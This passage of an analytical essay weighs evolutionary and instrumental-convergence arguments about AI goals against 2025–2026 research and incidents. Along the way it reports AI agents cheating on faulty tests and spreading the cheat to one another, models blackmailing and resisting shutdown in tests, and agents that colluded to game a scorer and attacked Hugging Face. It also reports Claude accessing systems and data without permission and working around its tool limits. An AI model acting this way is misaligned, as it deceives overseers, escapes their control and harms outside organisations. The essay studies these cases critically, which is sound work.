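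They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI will undergo selection in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from animals in the wild, where nobody chooses which ones reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich also take from Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian population, small random changes pass from parents to offspring. AI developers instead make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from anyone, so lines of descent mix. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that someone with foresight selects the AI systems.

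Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might breed AI for killing. Boudry and Friederich also consider whether firms in a ruthless market could produce selfish AI without wanting to. They reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer under commercial pressure, because companies lost customers after accidents and governments imposed rules. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor and that its designers understand it less well. But plant breeders worked for centuries without understanding genes, and they still controlled selection, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

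Selection by people protects them only from faults they can detect and care about. Aviation is an easier case than AI advice because a plane crash is public and investigators can usually work out what went wrong, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI adviser misled her.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, they could well evolve a drive to survive and dominate. But Boudry and Friederich think that even then, intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

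### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry take the possibility of feral AI more seriously. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. They think current trends may soon produce AI that can evolve in a Darwinian way. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, such AI could inherit improvements that earlier systems acquired, and could improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. The three researchers want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction.

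Boudry answered in a published commentary that they had overstated how close this danger is, though he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off affordable measures against severe harm. That principle is about how to act under uncertainty, so it doesn't settle how near the danger is. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest measuring how near it is by having regulators assess whether the whole system around a model could evolve, as well as what the model itself can do.

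### How far current AI meets the conditions

Models vary, but copies of the same model vary much less. A company may serve millions of people with copies that share a single set of weights. The copies receive different instructions and may keep different notes, but the weights don't change when some copies are used more than others. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) even claims that modern AI systems don't naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single units that can't generate it. Developers supply the variation instead, by trying different data and methods.

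Competition can shape a model less than training can. If a company builds eight candidate models and releases the best, its choice amounts to three bits of selection, while gradient descent adjusts billions of weights at every step. A subtle trait such as a tendency to hide mistakes is therefore more likely to come from training than from competition between finished models, although competition could help it spread.

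Retention works in several ways. Pope points out that developers train each new AI from scratch, so a new model need not inherit its predecessor's weights. Hendrycks in effect replies that retention doesn't require inherited weights, because developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments. They can also train a model on text that an earlier one wrote, or adapt existing weights to a new purpose. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models how the inheritance of acquired improvements, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance, changes the speed of adaptation.

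A trait that helps one model survive may not be passed on to its successors. Suppose half of all models resist replacement, and each of these leaves two successors while every other model leaves one. If successors always inherited their predecessor's behavior, the share of models that resist would rise from 50% to 67%. If retraining removes the trait from 40% of the successors that would have had it, the share falls to 40% instead. The full Price equation counts this loss in the term for differences between parents and offspring, and developers control much of that term.

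Differential fitness exists among AI models, because some gain users and others disappear. A company usually retires a model because it has a better or cheaper one, so the model's own behaviour may have little effect on when it is retired. But in August 2025, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for a time after complaints from users, many of whom had liked its warmth. A model can benefit from this kind of attachment without trying to survive.

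This case fits a prediction by Heylighen, who expects that AI will become sycophantic if users select it for its usefulness. He fears that a flattering chatbot will confirm people's delusions and make them more extreme. Hendrycks also lists sycophancy among the traits that might spread, but the two differ over whether an AI that keeps its users by pleasing them is a step towards one that controls them.

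### When evaluators can be fooled

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI that understands how people select it could hide its selfishness. They reply that this argument may be circular, because an AI would have no reason to hide selfishness unless it were already selfish. They also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

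Deception can spread without a selfish motive, however, if evaluators reward it by mistake. Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows this in a model where AI programs design their successors and a program's fitness is the amount of computing power humans give it. Harris thinks it is unhelpful to attribute intentions to these programs, since what a program produces follows mechanically from its code.

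Each redesign may produce a program quite unlike its parent, whereas mutations in DNA are small and roughly reversible. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree in which no line returns to an earlier design. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does, so a program whose first generation does very well can still lose. Suppose one line alternates between multiplying its numbers by 8 and by 1, while another always multiplies them by 3. The first has the higher average multiplier, 4.5, but after two generations it has grown 8-fold and the second 9-fold.

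Fitness may even fall forever if each program designs a worse one. Harris proves that it will instead approach the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of copies like itself.

Suppose a program's fitness is its real ability plus the extra credit it gets by deceiving evaluators. A program with an ability of 7 and a deception score of 3 beats an honest one with an ability of 9, and a program with scores of 9 and 3 beats both. Selection for the highest total therefore favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement.

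The model uses a fixed rule for fitness, so it leaves out evaluators who discover a trick and change their tests, as Boudry and Friederich expect them to. An objective test also helps only if it has no loopholes. But the charge of circularity fails, because the model only requires the programs to differ in how well they fool people.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) studies selection in human and AI populations together. Behaviour that benefits humans reduces an AI's immediate reproduction but strengthens people's capacity to support AI. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, but it favours no helpful behaviour if targeting falls below a minimum accuracy. As in Harris's model, none of this requires an AI to reason about human welfare.

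### How cheating spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up behaviour from one another without anyone retraining them. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem. They could also cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

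Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted each one. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. The higher rate was largely due to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a follow-up, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they saw that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't see it.

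When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters was 12% after three rounds.

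These results show that a behaviour can pass sideways between agents, much as Boudry and Friederich say ideas pass between companies. They are weaker evidence of lasting inheritance. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

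The experiments also did not select between agents by their results. Nobody made extra copies of the agents that cheated or shut down the honest ones, and the models' weights never changed. The cheating spread because agents read about it and imitated it. For this to be natural selection as Hendrycks describes it, successful cheating would also have to affect which agents people kept or what later models learned. That could happen if developers trained new models on work that the check had accepted.

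### Whether selection removes narrow goals

Competition might eventually determine the goals of AI systems, as in Bostrom's scenarios of unregulated evolution. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016), Telmo Menezes argues that only systems under evolutionary pressure would remain active, and that their implicit goal would be to persist. He argues that a designed superintelligence would find a way to rewrite its own goal, make it trivially easy to satisfy, and then stop doing anything.

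Systems that rewrote themselves to be idle would lose out to systems that didn't. But an agent that judges the future by its current goal has no reason to rewrite that goal. Menezes's conclusion depends on the agent valuing its own satisfaction instead of the outcome.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that selection works against narrow goals in particular. It grants that a highly intelligent paperclip-maximiser is possible and that intelligence needn't make an AI kind. But an agent devoted to paperclips would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake wouldn't have this burden. The post, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, therefore expects the means Bostrom describes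 to become final goals, with greater intelligence as the main one.

The post's main evidence is human history. People still love sweets and sex, but the urge that led primates to explore the next valley has also led people to map the cosmic microwave background. The post also lists findings that would count against its view, such as capable models preserving their exact training targets as their understanding of the world changed, or agents with rigid goals regularly beating agents that pursued intelligence.

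One commenter answered that ants are very successful without being clever. The commenter suggested that if small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt one another's methods, large numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete more intelligent ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a good answer about who would win a direct conflict, but organisms can succeed under natural selection without competing for control of the future.

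Another commenter thought the post had the wrong target, since the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones competition would produce. Others noted that people who worry about AI have long discussed how an agent's goal might change when its picture of the world changes.

A more basic difficulty is that a paperclip-maximiser can pursue intelligence as a means to making paperclips. Suppose a rival reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the paperclip-maximiser makes a few paperclips each year and grows by 9.9%. If they start out equal, the rival is less than 10% larger after a century, though about two and a half times as large after a thousand years. If the paperclip-maximiser postpones making any paperclips until it has no rivals left, it grows just as fast, and selection favours neither. Having to identify paperclips might slow the paperclip-maximiser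 down, but having to decide what counts as more intelligence might also slow down a rival that pursues intelligence for its own sake.

Instrumental convergence makes this difficulty worse. The more alike agents with different final goals behave while competing, the less competition can select among those goals. Selection would still remove agents that were too impatient to invest, or whose goals gave them no use for growth, but it might leave many different final goals among the rest.

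The post's author accepts that lock-in is the strongest objection to their view. An AI with a stupid goal might win once, gain control of everything and allow no further competition. The author replied in the comments that powers like Rome and the British Empire also dominated their worlds, but broke up when they stagnated. Those empires, however, had rivals beyond their borders and rulers who died. A singleton that could copy its goals exactly might have neither, and would then face much less selection than any empire did.

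## What current AI systems do in tests and in use

Training could give a language model many kinds of goals, or none that outlast a single task. Researchers have tested models to find out which, and in 2026 they also studied incidents in which AI agents did things nobody wanted. This work bears on whether models act towards stable, unified goals, and whether they pursue survival, resources and the other means on Bostrom's list without being told to.

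### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model may answer differently each time, so the researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and looked for the set of values that best predicted the answers:

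P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, and σ² is how much that value varies between answers. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.)

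The values predicted choices better in larger models. The largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for random choices. These models also valued gambles at close to the average value of the possible results, as an expected utility maximiser would. In more than 60% of their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option they valued most.

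A model that ranks outcomes on request might still ignore that ranking when it acts. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. When the choice was between two questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. This trend may partly reflect the tendency of several models to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was still −0.60 for questions, but it was only −0.25 for tasks from various occupations, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a choice swayed by position is incoherent whatever causes it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between being coherent about economic matters and ignoring economically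 irrelevant features.

The preferences that Wang and colleagues found look more like an animal's assorted drives than the pursuit of a single final goal. Models more strongly preferred the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they preferred technical work to work in real estate. Few of these preferences have an obvious source in what developers reward.

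A consistent ranking may not motivate a model either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out how seven models ranked outcomes, including policies and saving lives in different countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each piece was for a competition, and the prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won.

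Other language models compared the pieces without knowing what the sponsor would fund. Work done for an outcome the writer ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers urged a model to do its best, that work won 76.8% of the time, so the models could write better. Their work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, so they did respond to some consequences, which is evidence against the explanation that they just didn't believe in the sponsor.

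Bostrom's argument applies only to goals that guide what an agent does, because an agent has no reason to gather means for any others. If a model says it would prefer a policy but won't write a better essay to bring it about, it is unlikely to seek money or power for that purpose.

### How fully models pursue an assigned goal

The goals that most obviously guide a model's actions are the ones in its instructions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores how fully a model pursues such a goal with this formula:

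GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score from acting at random, and R* is what the model would score if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. The model's towers average 16.5 cm, random towers average 15 cm, and the model would average 17 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

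Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each skill separately. In one test, a model could measure a block as many times as it liked before stating its height, with a random error of about 10% in each measurement. In the full task, it had to measure three to five blocks and build the tallest two-block tower. Every model measured each block fewer times in the full task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then did not do so.

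Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of what it could do. The models ranked much the same from task to task, and the ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a general trait of a model.

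These models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers couldn't properly test models that reason at length before acting, so current models may score higher. Even a perfect score would be evidence only of local optimisation, because the researchers chose the goal. A low score might also mean the model was pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which could conflict with careful measurement.

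### Whether failures are systematic or erratic

An AI that does something its developers didn't intend might be consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it might make a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study connected with Anthropic, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They used a standard formula from statistics:

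error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 0. If a model answers 4 half the time and 2 the other half, its average is 3, so bias² is 9. Each answer is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1 and error-incoherence is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. If it answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its average is right, so all of the error comes from variance and error-incoherence is 100%.

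The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This might be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied more.

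Larger models weren't always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, they were more consistent on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest ones were somewhat more erratic, although that trend was noisy. In another experiment, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As network size increased, bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

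Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics object that their measure, error-incoherence, can't support this conclusion. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as very incoherent, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. The share can also rise while variance falls. If a larger model cuts bias² from 90 to 2 and variance from 10 to 8, error-incoherence rises from 10% to 80%, even though the larger model is less erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are compatible with other conclusions.

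The researchers also mention a large exception. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the models had learned from badly chosen rewards. They worry that if developers do reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. People who expect AI to have dangerous goals usually have that case in mind.

### How these findings can all be true

Models' consistent preferences are compatible with their erratic failures. Stating a preference between two outcomes takes a single word, while a programming task may take hundreds of steps. If a model has a 99% chance of staying on course at each step and can't recover from a mistake, it has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps. It might go wrong somewhere different on every attempt, even if its ranking of outcomes never changed.

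A model can therefore have consistent preferences, mostly ignore them while working, put moderate effort into assigned tasks, and make unpredictable mistakes on long ones. More capable models are more consistent, which fits Katja Grace's view that there is a real force towards coherence, although these models presumably became consistent through training and not by losing money to traders. None of the studies found a model directing everything it did at one final goal, but they don't rule one out, because they weren't designed to detect a goal that a model hides or rarely gets a chance to act on.

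### Preferences about power and change

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models value some things as means to an end. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to a good or a bad outcome. In one, the first situation might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second 20%. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, somebody who values the situations only for their results should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' values came closer to this pattern than smaller models' did. The pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

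The researchers then scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. Models moderately preferred outcomes that gave an AI power without force, and this preference didn't change with capability. More capable models tended to dislike power gained by force more strongly, though there were exceptions among them. Models also moderately preferred outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves would multiply. Of the preferences tested, this is the closest to the goal of reproduction that the evolutionary claim predicts, but it was one among many.

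Some results concern what models value for its own sake. GPT-4o, for example, valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If it values its wellbeing for its own sake, it has a reason to survive apart from the one Bostrom gives, which is that survival helps an agent achieve its other goals.

Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal-content integrity, Bostrom's term for keeping one's final goals unchanged, although Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't indicate that present models actively resist such changes. A simpler explanation is that a model that prefers peace to war may dislike a future in which it prefers war because that future sounds bad, not because it has worked out what it would do differently. Researchers could test between these explanations by asking about a reversal that happens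 just before the model's permanent retirement. A model that wants to keep its preferences so that it can act on them should hardly mind this reversal, since it would have little time left to act.

Wang and colleagues gave models "free time", with web search and a command line, to do whatever they chose. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A model with a strong tendency to gather resources would be unlikely to choose these activities. But each session lasted at most ten turns, so gathering resources would have brought little benefit, and a model without a long-term goal would have had no reason to gather them.

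### Blackmail and rival explanations

"Agentic Misalignment", a 2025 Anthropic study, found that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios where doing harm could protect them. The scenarios involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In the best-known one, a model handling a company's email discovers that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair.

If a model blackmails someone because being replaced would keep it from finishing its work, it is doing what Bostrom predicts. But the blackmail could have other causes, and each suggests a different change to the test.

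| Possible cause | What should stop the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's survival would help it achieve its goal | Arranging for the goal to succeed without the model |
| The model is imitating stories about AI | Training on different stories, or presenting the same choice in an unfamiliar plot |
| The model thinks the situation is a test or a game | Making the situation convincing |
| The instructions are unclear | Stating plainly that shutdown or replacement takes priority |
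| The model has a habit of finishing tasks | Announcing the shutdown after the task is complete |

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. A model that imitates a fictional villain can still do real damage, but this explanation fits Amodei's warning about rebellious machines in science fiction better than it fits Bostrom's argument, because the drive to survive would come from stories rather than from reasoning about how to achieve a goal.

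Newer models are harder to test this way because they often recognise the test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which found many clear examples, in all three scenarios, of output identifying the scenario as a test. Anthropic decided not to publish full results because it wasn't confident that they represented what the model would do in a real emergency. This makes reassuring results hard to interpret. It also casts doubt on harmful ones, since a model that recognises the story as invented may be doing what the story seems to call for.

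In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic collected cases of models altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. Some of the motives described, such as protecting another model, aren't on Bostrom's list. An agent might protect an ally because the ally is useful, but it might also have learned from human writing that one should protect others.

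### Shutdown experiments

The research group Palisade tested whether models would resist shutdown in a scenario without a dramatic plot. It gave models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a script to switch them off. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some models resisted, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4.

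Critics replied that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to answer all the questions and to let the script run, without being told which mattered more. The results support this explanation for only some models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that adding a prompt telling models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. The paper also suggests that most of the results from twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

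Unclear instructions can't fully explain why Grok 4 resisted shutdown. It may have had an instrumental reason, since it had to keep running to answer the remaining questions, or it may have learned to finish whatever it starts. To test this, researchers could tell the model that another system will answer the remaining questions equally well. Its survival would then make no difference to the result, so an agent that valued survival only as a means should let itself be switched off, while a model with a habit of finishing might keep answering.

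*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also lists three claims the experiments would have to support to justify fears of catastrophe: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, some future systems will too, and those future systems will do so when their actions are leading to disaster. Avoiding a script during a quiz is evidence for the first claim, but the paper questions whether it is enough for the third. The experiments bear on Bostrom's inference that agents will pursue certain means because those means are useful to them, but not on his later claim that a machine could overcome all opposition.

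### A simulated struggle for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) uses a design that avoids some of these problems. Language-model agents live on a grid where they can see nearby energy sources and send messages to one another. Moving uses 2 units of energy per step, staying still uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The instructions describe the surroundings and the available actions but don't tell the agents to survive or assign them a task to finish.

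Removing the task rules out one explanation for an agent's survival behavior, but it also removes the goal that survival was supposed to serve, and Bostrom's argument is about agents that have such a goal. An agent that looks for energy in this world may value survival for its own sake, or it may be copying what living things do in nature and in the many games that work this way.

Observing when agents reproduce could help distinguish some of these explanations. With 160 units of energy and no food, an agent that stays still lasts 160 steps, but one that reproduces first lasts only 10 steps. An agent whose only goal was its own survival would reproduce only if it expected its offspring to help it, while one that was imitating animals might reproduce whenever it could. To test whether agents try to survive for instrumental reasons, researchers could give them unrelated goals, only some of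 which required a long life, and see whether only the agents with those goals tried harder to stay alive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers decide in advance which temptation to offer in tests like these, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents found one that nobody had planned. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, and some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent most of their effort trying to get the automatic scorer to pass them without a real solution. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

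METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists other aims stated in the agents' written reasoning, such as finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining shared infrastructure or credentials.

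This is better evidence for Bostrom's argument than the blackmail tests. The agents' goal was a passing score, and they sought information and computing resources to get it, although nobody had told them to seek either. In Thorstad's terms, this is a case of Goal Pursuit, but it doesn't support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because the agents showed no sign of seeking lasting control over people.

The incident also shows how a modest goal can lead to a lot of activity. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers the test asked for. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, so, like Bostrom's machine with its 32 paperclips, they couldn't be sure they had succeeded. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't built any such check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

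The agents showed much less concern for their own survival. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and others deliberately ended their runs so that the rest could learn something about the scorer. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bostrom, who accepts that an agent with many copies may not care what happens to any one of them. Many agents also believed that they had already ruined their own chances of passing. Suppose such an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and ending its run would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.01 expected passes and gain 1 for the group. But this gives the agent a reason to end its run only if it cares whether the others pass, and a goal of passing its own test wouldn't make it care.

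Many of the 700 agents joined the attack after reading about plans already under way, much as agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A single agent coordinated much of the research into cheating. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received assignments that came from it, directly or through other agents. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

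A habit of finishing tasks may also have contributed. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of it. A fair test would give agents full marks for reporting that a task is impossible. An agent that wanted the score would then have no reason to cheat, but one with a strong habit of finishing tasks might continue anyway.

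The evidence also limits what anyone can infer about the agents' motives. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read closely, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning also may not show everything that caused its actions.

### Claude's unintended actions

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four less serious cases, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude's false belief makes these cases poor evidence that it would knowingly attack a real target, although a more careful agent might have noticed the error and stopped.

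Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Such behaviour therefore seems rare, unless Claude overlooked some cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data it wasn't supposed to have, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world effects.

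According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls "persistence". When Claude couldn't complete a task the way it was supposed to, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. This happened during ordinary work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what Claude was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give AI vague instructions every day.

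Persistence is consistent with an earlier assessment of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic said it didn't believe the model had dangerous coherent goals but had seen it willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. An agent can find and use forbidden means without having any goal beyond its current task. The October cases therefore bear on the same step of Bostrom's argument as the attack on Hugging Face, but they give less support to his prediction about resources. An agent that valued resources for many future purposes would probably keep the access it gained and look for more, but none of the four kinds of behaviour Anthropic lists involves Claude stockpiling anything for later.
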